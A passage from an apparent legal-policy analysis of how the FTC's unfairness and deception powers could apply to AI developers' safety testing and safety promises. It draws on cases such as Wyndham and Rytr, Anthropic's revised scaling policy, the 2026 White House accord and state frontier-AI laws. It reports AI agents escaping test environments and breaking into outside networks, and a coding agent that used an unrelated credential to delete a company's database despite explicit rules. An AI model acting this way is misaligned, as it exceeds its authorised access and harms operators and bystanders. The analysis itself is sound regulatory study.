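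The developer might also argue that an internal test is not a trade practice because it involves no sale, but this argument is weak. Section 5 covers practices "affecting commerce", developers test models in order to sell them, and the break-in interferes with another business.

### Is a rare catastrophe "likely"?

Developers also test for disasters that will probably never happen, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Section 45(n) covers a future injury only if it is "likely". In the LabMD case, the commissioners and three appeals judges disagreed about whether a small chance of a very large loss can qualify.

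Suppose that each newly released model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Few people would call that likely, but if ten developers each released 20 such models a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2% a year, or about 50% over 35 years. An FTC complaint, however, concerns the conduct of one company, which could truthfully reply that its own model would almost certainly cause no disaster. Suing companies one at a time is therefore a poor way to control a risk that builds up across the industry.

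Officials appointed by both parties have also shown little interest in bringing such a case. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, staff at the FTC (2025) wrote that "speculation about human extinction" was well beyond the agency's immediate concerns, and focused instead on fraud, impersonation, commercial surveillance and illegal discrimination. A few months earlier, in a dissenting statement, Commissioner Ferguson (2024) mentioned "doomsayers" who feared for the survival of civilization, and he urged his colleagues not to "succumb to the panic or hype". Both documents predate the agent break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

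The FTC could avoid much of this difficulty by suing over the smaller, more common injuries that the same weakness causes. For example, an agent that keeps getting out of its test environment will probably damage somebody's computers long before it causes a disaster. The FTC could prove that this damage was likely, and an order to isolate the test environment better would also reduce the risk of a disaster.

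### Could people have protected themselves?

The developer would argue that an on-screen notice warned the chatbot's injured user that the model can make mistakes and that people should ask a doctor about medicines. But the notice doesn't identify which answers are dangerous, and someone who needs to ask about medicines probably can't recognize a wrong answer. A judge might still think that an adult who had read the notice could easily have called a pharmacist.

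Much would depend on how the developer had marketed the chatbot. If it had advertised the chatbot as a source of health advice, it would struggle to argue that users were at fault for following that advice. The FTC made a similar argument about Wyndham's privacy policy.

Users also cannot choose the better-tested of two models if they cannot tell which one it is. The FTC recognized this kind of problem in its 1980 statement. But TechFreedom's *The FTC Used to Care About Tradeoffs* quotes a passage from the statement that would help developers. In that passage, the commissioners observed that a seller who omits complex technical data may make it harder for buyers to choose, but may also be able to charge them less. The FTC would therefore need to do more than show that a developer had withheld its test results.

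Publishing the test results might not protect users much, because a user who reads that a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations cannot tell whether the answer they received is dangerous.

People who receive the fraudulent bank messages never chose the model and don't know that it wrote the text. Many people recognize a scam by its clumsy wording, and a model that writes fluently removes that clue. This weakens any argument the developer could make that the recipients should have called their bank before sending money, as careful people do.

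The company that the agent hacked did not know about the test and could not prepare for it, but it could have fixed the security hole that the agent used. If the hole was old and well known, the developer might persuade a judge that the company could reasonably have avoided its loss. This argument would not work against the hacked company's own customers, who cannot inspect its servers, just as Wyndham's guests could not inspect a hotel's computers. On this element, the FTC has a better case for bystanders than for the people who use the product.

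### Was skipping the test worth it?

Finally, the FTC must show that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Here is how the comparison might work for the chatbot, using invented figures.

The chatbot has ten million users, and one in 100,000 of them suffers harm worth $20,000, for a total of $2 million. A $500,000 test would have prevented 60% of that harm, or $1.2 million. Skipping the test saved the developer $500,000 but cost its users $1.2 million, so the practice fails the cost-benefit part of the unfairness test.

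Suppose testing would also have delayed the release by a few weeks, and getting the model sooner was worth $0.10 to each user. The delay would then have cost users $1 million. Suppose too that the model has the 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss from such a disaster is $1 million, and the test would have cut this by 60% too, which is $600,000.

| What the judge counts | Harm the test prevents | Cost of testing | Result of skipping the test |
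|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injuries and the price of the test | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Unfair |
| Ordinary injuries, the price and the delay | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Not unfair |
| All of these and the possible disaster | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | Unfair, if so small a chance counts as "likely" |

Without the disaster, skipping the test is unfair only if the delay would cost each user less than $0.07. With the disaster, the threshold rises to $0.13. Nobody can measure the value of getting a chatbot a few weeks early to within a few cents, so the FTC would do better to choose a case in which the harm and the benefit differ widely, as it did with Nomad.

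The developer and the FTC would also argue about what belongs in the table. The FTC could say that users already had last year's model, so the delay deprived them only of the new model's improvements. It could add that the developer could have released the new model to a small group while testing continued. The developer might reply that the new model gives safer medical advice than the old one. In that case, delay would also put people in hospital, and a judge would have to subtract those injuries from the ones testing prevents.

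It is also unclear whether the possible disaster belongs in the table. The FTC could argue that the ordinary injuries are likely enough to satisfy the statute, and that a judge should then weigh every harm according to its probability. The Third Circuit's description of the *Wyndham* test supports this, because it includes the probability and expected size of harms. But § 45(n) requires the same injury to be likely, hard to avoid and greater than the benefits. On a strict reading, a judge would weigh only the likely injuries and exclude the disaster.

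The two sides would disagree more about which practice to weigh. If each of the ten million users gets $5 of value from the chatbot, it is worth $50 million to them, far more than the $2 million in harm. A developer would want the judge to compare those two numbers, because almost any popular product would pass that comparison. The FTC would ask the judge to weigh only the decision to skip the test.

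The FTC has the better argument on this point. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit considered the cost of stronger security, not the usefulness of hotels. Similarly, in *International Harvester*, the FTC condemned the failure to warn, not the sale of tractors. But the agency has to write its complaint carefully, because if it asks a court to take the whole product off the market, the judge will reasonably want to know what users would lose.

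### Would a test have found the fault?

Section 45(n) requires that the practice "causes or is likely to cause" the injury. If the practice is skipping a test, the FTC has to explain what the test would have changed. The test would have changed nothing if it had missed the fault, or if the developer had seen the result and released the model anyway.

This was a small problem for the FTC in the Nomad case, because a single test of the right kind would have exposed the flaw. A generative model's faults can be much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 100,000 ordinary conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Testers improve their odds by concentrating on risky subjects. If questions about mixing medicines produce a dangerous answer one time in 100, about 300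 of those questions give the same 95% chance.

A developer could defend itself by showing that competent testers would probably have missed the fault. The defense would be weak if the fault concerned a subject widely known to be risky, and stronger if it appeared only after an unusual combination of requests.

The Third Circuit's reasoning about foreseeable crimes helps the FTC when a criminal directly causes the victim's injury. The FTC must still show some link between the missing test and the injury, and neither *Wyndham* nor *LabMD* settled how strong that link must be.

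Suppose the $500,000 test had only a 30% chance of finding the fault, and finding it would have prevented all $2 million in harm. The test would have prevented $600,000 in harm on average, so it was still worth buying, but it would probably have missed the fault. An injured user who sued for compensation would usually have to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and so would lose. The FTC has a better argument when it asks only for an order about future conduct, because a company that regularly skips tests like this one will injure more people in the long run. But the developer would return to the word "likely" and argue that skipping this particular test was not likely to cause harm.

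The FTC can reduce this problem by describing the practice more broadly. It has often accused companies of several failures "taken together", and it could likewise allege that a developer tested too little, ignored complaints and did not monitor what its chatbot told people about medicines. It would then have to show that the missing measures as a group would have prevented much of the harm, which is easier than proving that one test would have caught one fault.

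The developer's own documents may also provide the proof. If an engineer warned that nobody had checked the medical answers, as an engineer at Nomad warned about untested code, the company could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the fault. If the developer ran the test, saw the dangerous answers and released the model anyway, there is no need to infer what a test would have found.

### Is a developer responsible for what its customers do?

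In the fraud case, a criminal decided to steal and the developer only supplied a tool. The FTC has taken both sides on whether a developer is responsible for this kind of misuse, both times in its action against the AI writing company Rytr.

Rytr's service drafted emails, song lyrics, job descriptions and some forty other kinds of text, including customer reviews. To generate a review, a subscriber entered a few keywords or a product title, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts at a time. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. According to the FTC's complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, and 114 had each generated more than 1,000. The drafts often included specific details unrelated to what the subscriber had typed.

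In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, accused Rytr of deception and unfairness. It alleged that the "likely only use" of Rytr's option for generating reviews was to help people post fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

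The deception claim relied on an old theory called "means and instrumentalities". In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against a clothing company that had falsely labeled its clothes as wool. Retailers knew the labels were false, but shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for supplying the means of fraud. The FTC later used the theory against companies that made punch boards for illegal lotteries. Lekas, writing for a software industry association, argued that Rytr appeared to be the first company the FTC had pursued under this theory over a product that was not deceptive in itself.

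Ferguson objected for much the same reason. He wrote that almost anything could help someone deceive, including pencils, printers and billboards. In his view, the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses breaks the law only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that had licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew that the company was using the name to deceive buyers, and did nothing to stop it. Ferguson did not think the FTC should threaten AI developers with liability for every illegal use that "some clever fraudster might find".

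In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2024) separately criticized the unfairness claim. She pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single draft that anyone had posted, and wrote that unfairness requires "proof—not speculation—of harm". She also thought the FTC had ignored the benefits of a drafting tool. For example, a draft review of dog shampoo might mention shedding, and so remind the customer that their dog had been shedding more since they started using the shampoo.

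The FTC sided with the dissenters and set aside the order on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners, now led by Ferguson, found no facts in the 2024 complaint showing that injury was likely, and no evidence that the tool had almost no legitimate use. They added that consumers benefit from new tools even though "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". They also relied on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review old orders that might burden AI innovation.

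The dissenters were right about the injury, since the FTC should have been able to find at least one fake review if the tool had produced so many. They were less convincing about what Rytr had reason to know. A subscriber with 10,000 drafts, delivered three at a time, would still have more than 3,300 different reviews. A marketing agency might have an honest use for that many, but Rytr had good reason to ask what they were for. The FTC dismissed these numbers in its 2025 order because the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any misuse or that anyone had published the reviews. A more careful investigation might have found evidence of both.

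The hypothetical fraud case avoids the main weakness of the case against Rytr because its victims have actually lost their savings. The FTC would still have to deal with Ferguson's knowledge condition, which is not entirely clear from his dissent. In one passage he requires only that the supplier have "reason to know", but in his conclusion he writes that the government must show that the defendant "knew".

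The difference strongly affects whether developers have reason to test their models. If the FTC had to prove actual knowledge, a developer would be safer if it never tested its model for fraud, since testing could give it that knowledge. A "reason to know" standard removes the incentive to avoid testing, but it can reach too far. Every developer has reason to know that some criminals will use its model to write scams. If that general knowledge were enough, every general-purpose model would be illegal, the result Ferguson was trying to prevent.

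A court could take a middle course by requiring more specific knowledge. The developer might know about a particular customer, such as an account that has written 10,000 messages in the name of the same bank. Or it might have reason to know that its model is unusually easy to misuse, because competing models refuse requests that it accepts. A developer that tested its model against others would discover that its model is easier to misuse.

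The FTC could also try to avoid the question of knowledge by pleading only unfairness. Ferguson took his knowledge requirement mostly from deception cases, while the Third Circuit in *Wyndham* treated foreseeable harm as enough for unfairness. But Wyndham held its guests' card numbers and failed to protect them, whereas the developer in the fraud case never had anything that belonged to the victims. *Neovi* is a closer precedent because the company supplied a tool that strangers used to steal. Even so, Neovi created and delivered the checks, and had plenty of evidence that fraudsters were using its site.

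The 2025 order does not bind a court or a later commission, but it shows what the present commissioners want to see before they sue. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients that the FTC now distinguishes theoretical risks from actual consumer harm. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as ruling out cases that depend mainly on speculation about what customers might do. If a later commission tried to revive the 2024 theory, a developer could cite the 2025 order in its defense, and a judge could consider the agency's change of position.

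### Is a developer responsible for what its agents do?

Ferguson sounded much tougher at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, and said that nobody would blame the tool "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official about responsibility for autonomous agents. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the records later showed it following instructions.

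These remarks can be reconciled with the Rytr dissent, because in both Ferguson puts the responsibility on the person who uses the tool. Rytr only made the tool, and its subscribers decided what to do with the drafts. In the agent case, the developer both made the agent and set it to work, so there is no independent customer to blame. Brinsa reaches a similar conclusion and notes that Ferguson, on the day he dissented in Rytr, supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which had itself made false claims about its "robot lawyer".

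Ferguson had not come to favor broad regulation of AI either. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). At the Reuters event he still thought it was too early for new laws. By then even Khan, who had disagreed with him about Rytr, was making a related argument. *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that she wanted the government to enforce existing laws against AI companies. They probably still disagree about how much harm the FTC has to prove before it acts.

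Ferguson's principle works less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do. In April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When the agent ran into a problem with a password or similar credential, it found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. According to Brinsa, the agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, but PocketOS had also left the second credential where the agent could find it.

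PocketOS does not seem solely responsible for its data loss, even though it was the one using the agent. One company had built the model, another had built the coding tool, and the cloud provider had let the agent delete the data without a second confirmation. An unfairness case would not require the FTC to decide who had given the agent its orders. The agency could ask which of these companies had left out an inexpensive safeguard, and whether that omission was likely to cause substantial injury. It sued Wyndham on similar grounds, over weak data security that had let hackers steal card numbers.

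The FTC may therefore be better off without Ferguson's claim that agents only follow instructions. The developer in the invented case is clearly responsible if the agent did exactly what it was told, and is still responsible if the agent ignored its instructions, because the developer tested a hacking agent on a system connected to the internet. The claim could even hurt the FTC in cases about products already on sale, because a developer could use it to shift the blame to its customers.

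The FTC also does not have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair, so carelessness in isolating a model can be enough. By contrast, prosecutors using the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, must prove that someone intended the unauthorized access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports about one of the 2026 break-ins would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a former Justice Department official would not look to the current statute for such cases. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports doubts among experts about whether US law covers rogue agents, even though the White House prefers lawsuits to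 new rules.

Each new incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent broke out could claim not to have known this might happen. The judges in *Wyndham* reasoned similarly about the second and third attacks on the hotel chain. Kajunju's argument goes further by treating one developer's accident as a warning to all the others. That is reasonable when the accident is public and the agents are similar, and the FTC already expected Drizly to have learned from the agency's case against Uber. A developer could still reply that, because earlier break-ins had done little damage, it could foresee another break-in but not substantial injury.

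Ferguson's positions are consistent, but together they leave a gap in enforcement before a model is released. The model has not injured anyone, and a developer that has done little testing can say it did not know of any danger. The FTC could still act if it had good evidence that injury was likely, such as a string of accidents with similar models. But it would probably wait for someone to suffer a loss if it followed the approach it took in setting aside the Rytr order.

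## Can a developer's broken safety promise be treated as deception?

A developer's broken safety promise can be treated as deception if the promise was clear and mattered to the people who bought or used the product. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness because the FTC does not have to weigh harms against benefits and, according to Fair's (2019) outline of FTC law, "need not prove actual injury".

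The FTC can also judge a company against its own statements. In *Wyndham*, it could compare a privacy policy that described encryption with hotels that kept card numbers in readable text. If a developer says that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has seen, the FTC does not need to decide how much testing is reasonable.

### Facts, promises and aims

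Statements about the past or present, such as "we tested this model's ability to hack", are the easiest to prove false. A promise about the future is harder, because the company may have meant it at the time. The FTC's 1983 policy letter lists "failure to perform promised services" among practices found deceptive, but a developer could answer that its customers paid for a chatbot and that safety tests were never a service it owed them. The FTC would then argue that the promise also described the present, since a company that promises to test every model implies that it has the staff to do so and intends to use them. If internal emails showed otherwise, the promise would have been misleading from the start.

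A stated aim commits a company to less than a promise does. "We aim to have outsiders review every model" is misleading only if the company is not really trying to do this or knows it cannot succeed.

Developers mix promises and aims in the same document. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, says in the version that took effect in February, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Anyone can check that promise against the reports' publication dates. The policy also promises, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". These are safeguards, including filters on what the model will answer, meant to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Checking this second promise would take an expert, because the policy adds that the details may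 change.

By contrast, Anthropic calls its plans for improving safety "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also recommends industry-wide measures but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The most precise promises in Anthropic's policy are about paperwork, while its statements about how safe the models will be are qualified. A late risk report would be an obvious breach, but few customers would have chosen a different chatbot because of it. Customers would care much more if a model helped someone make a weapon, but Anthropic has already written that it "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting.

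### Which statements would support a case?

A specific promise is not enough for a deception case. Consumers also have to come across it, directly or through someone else, and it has to be likely to affect what they buy or do. The table ranks five kinds of statement from the most useful to the FTC to the least:

| Statement | Is it specific? | Do consumers see it? | Does it affect their choice? |
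|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and sales material | Sometimes | Yes | Usually, since that is its purpose |
| Published test results | Usually | Mainly business buyers | Often, for those buyers |
| Safety frameworks | In parts | Rarely | Perhaps, for careful business buyers |
| Usage policies | Mostly about what users may do | Users accept them, but few read them | Seldom |
| Pledges to governments | Rarely | Yes, in the news | Doubtful |

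Context can turn a vague word into a factual claim. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, gives an example from tests that went wrong at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic told its model in a prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. No customer was meant to read the prompt, so it was not advertising. But if a salesperson tells a business that a developer's agents run in "isolated" environments, the business may buy for that reason. The developer also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so it must check the network before advertising isolation.

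Accurate test results can still mislead. A developer might test a model in March, publish the results, and change the model in May without repeating the tests. Customers would naturally take the results to describe the model they are using. Few ordinary users open a technical report, but under its 1983 letter the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. A report could therefore be deceptive if it misled the small businesses that used it to choose a model.

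Usage policies mostly tell customers what they may not do, so a customer who breaks the rules by committing fraud does not make the developer's statement false. A policy makes a claim about the developer only where it describes the developer's own conduct, such as monitoring accounts and closing those used for fraud.

An ordinary privacy policy may be more useful to the FTC than a safety framework. According to Brinsa, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. These users had not opted out of having their data used for training, but that does not mean they agreed to have their images posted on another website. If OpenAI had promised to protect uploads, the FTC could argue without a new legal theory about AI, because it already argued against Eli Lilly that promising privacy means promising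 to take appropriate steps to protect it.

A developer cannot correct a misleading advertisement with a warning that its customers are unlikely to see. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but people choosing a chatbot do not usually read prospectuses.

### Can the FTC enforce the White House accord?

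On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to:

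- use "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive reports on it.

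The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Even so, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the companies' commitments.

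He is right in principle, because Section 5 covers voluntary statements. No law required Wyndham to describe its encryption, but the FTC could still sue over the description. If a company signed the accord and never hired an auditor, pointing to the word "morally" would be a weak defense, since consumers expect companies to keep moral commitments too.

The promised auditor and board committee are also specific enough to check. Earlier pledges gave the FTC less to check. In July 2023, four of the same six companies made commitments to the Biden administration under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). That heading alone does not define how safe a product must be. Diplomatic language can be even vaguer. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration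 on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions", which a developer could endorse without promising to do anything in particular.

In the Joint Commitment, the companies promised only that their controls would be "robust". The part about hacking describes what those controls are for, although read literally it is a guarantee that every new break-in would violate. A developer whose agent escaped despite serious precautions would therefore have a good defense. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually give "robust" a clearer meaning. The accord cannot help the FTC with the break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed, because those happened before the promise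 was made.

The FTC would have more trouble showing that the accord affected consumers' choices. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll shows that people care about safety, but not that they would choose a chatbot because its developer had signed an accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed, so the accord could not help a customer choose between their products. The FTC would have to argue that the accord persuaded people to choose one of these companies over a smaller rival, or to use AI at all.

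The companies could also argue that they were discussing public policy with the government, not selling anything. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) acknowledged that its authority was limited to commercial speech. The factors it cited for identifying such speech, from a 1988 decision involving the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, include whether the speaker is promoting a product and has an economic motive. The accord says that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu. Both statements suggest an economic motive. But the accord does not advertise a product, and it discusses possible future laws, so a judge could reasonably treat it as political speech.

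Most of these difficulties would disappear if a company repeated the pledge in its marketing. If it told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC would have an ordinary false advertising case. States have already made deception claims against OpenAI, and could bring a similar case under their own laws.

### When can a company take a promise back?

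Anthropic publicly withdrew its best-known safety promise. Its original framework said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering deployment as well as development. When Anthropic replaced the framework in February 2026, it confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", Firstpost reported.

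Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

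They may be right as a matter of trust, but the FTC would have a weak deception case. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it worried about, in which one developer paused while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen". If Anthropic had never reached the point where it had to pause, it withdrew the promise before breaking it. It also announced the change and says it had always intended the policy to be a "living document". Its public list of versions shows three more revisions between February and the end of May.

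The FTC would have a much better case against a company that crossed its own safety threshold and then rewrote its policy to hide that. It would also have a good case if executives had secretly decided to abandon a promise that their sales staff kept repeating.

A company that reserves the right to change a policy can still break the law by changing it. The FTC ruled that Orkin acted unfairly when it raised the annual fee fixed in its customers' contracts. In 2004 the agency accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway then weakened its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC alleged that this retroactive change was unfair, and Gateway settled. In both cases, customers had already paid money or handed over information under the old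 terms.

The same reasoning could apply to a safety promise. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 on January 1 for a year's use of a model because the developer has promised to withdraw any model that fails its safety tests. On February 1 the developer drops the promise. Customers who sign up in March can read the new policy first, but the clinic has already paid $55,000 for the remaining eleven months. The developer could mostly fix this by telling the clinic about the change and offering to refund that money. A customer who pays monthly has much less to lose and can cancel.

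The FTC could prove deception without finding a customer like the clinic, but such a customer would be good evidence that the promise mattered. If the FTC also alleged that the change was unfair, it would need a loss like the clinic's to show a substantial injury.

A developer that changes its framework should also correct its advertisements and sales material, since people who heard the old promise from a salesperson may never look at the new policy. Some of the people who relied most on Anthropic's promise to pause may have been employees who joined the company because of it. The deception test would give them little protection, because it concerns what consumers buy and do.

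### Would developers simply stop making promises?

The main objection to these cases is that they would discourage developers from publishing safety commitments. The FTC could check a developer's conduct against a detailed published framework, but a rival that published nothing would have no promise to break. Lawyers would advise the first developer to replace "we will" with "we aim to", or to stop publishing. Customers and researchers would then know less about how companies test their models.

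Anthropic turned commitments into goals in its new policy and gave competition as the reason, which shows that a company can make this change even without an FTC case. The risk of being sued would give other developers another reason to do the same.

A developer that makes no safety promises can still face an unfairness claim. The FTC sued BJ's Wholesale Club over its data security without alleging that the company had promised anything. Silence can also be deceptive. In its 1983 letter, the FTC said that selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, and it listed selling hazardous or systematically defective products without adequate disclosures as an example of deception. A developer that sold a medical chatbot knowing that it often gave dangerous advice would therefore have to disclose this. The argument is less useful for rare faults, because the FTC decided in *International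 Harvester* that accidents affecting fewer than one tractor in 100,000 did not make the company's silence deceptive.

Some developers cannot stay silent, because state laws require them to publish their safety frameworks. Others would lose business if they refused to answer customers' questions about testing. A bank choosing between two models, for example, would probably prefer the developer that answers in writing. If every developer gave only vague answers, the bank would at least know that none had promised much, and it could run its own tests or ask for a promise in the contract.

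The FTC could also limit the damage by choosing its cases carefully. Suing over false advertisements or invented test results would not discourage anything useful, but suing over missed goals might. Anthropic says it will publish updates on whether it has achieved the goals in its safety plans. If the FTC treated an honest report of failure as proof of deception, other developers would have good reason not to publish goals.

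## What would count as reasonable testing of a generative model?

No US statute lists the tests a developer must run before it releases a model, and no court has ruled on how much testing is enough. A developer could still have fair notice, because under *Wyndham* it only needs to be able to foresee that a court might find its testing inadequate. AI developers have had plenty of published guidance since 2023, but most of it explains how to organize and report tests, and very little specifies which tests to run or what result is good enough.

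### What the guidance and the laws require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework advises organizations to identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers twelve risks, including confident false answers and easier access to information about weapons. The profile recommends testing before release but warns that existing tests may be inadequate or may not match the way people will use the model. It does not specify how much testing is enough.

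NIST also houses the government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As the US AI Safety Institute, its earlier name, the center drafted guidelines on preventing deliberate misuse of models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft until March 2025. CAISI has since drafted practices for automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. A developer accused of inadequate testing would quote NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where the agency wrote that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

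International guidance has similar gaps. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out good practice for evaluations but excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. The FTC would most need an agreed standard on these subjects.

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, reviews its safeguards before release and uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model,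 it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

SB 53 lets developers decide what goes in the framework, including their own danger thresholds. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, as saying the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes this. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

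*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that early rules may lock in practices that turn out not to work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's legislators therefore wrote SB 53 to let companies design their own practices but make them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable, but this approach leaves SB 53 without a list of required tests that the FTC could use.

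New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53 but requires somewhat more detail in the framework. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which California's law does not give its own agency (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York could use that power to specify tests. Illinois will require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

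Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers of these models operate everywhere. That is true of the paperwork the laws require, but the laws cover only part of what the FTC cares about. They focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm from a chatbot giving one user dangerous advice about medicines is far below that threshold.

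The agent break-ins of 2026 exposed another gap in the state laws. In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law's definitions help to explain this: a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or involves a catastrophe or certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer. The state laws are therefore more useful as evidence about rare disasters, which the FTC would struggle to call "likely", than about the ordinary injuries it could prove.

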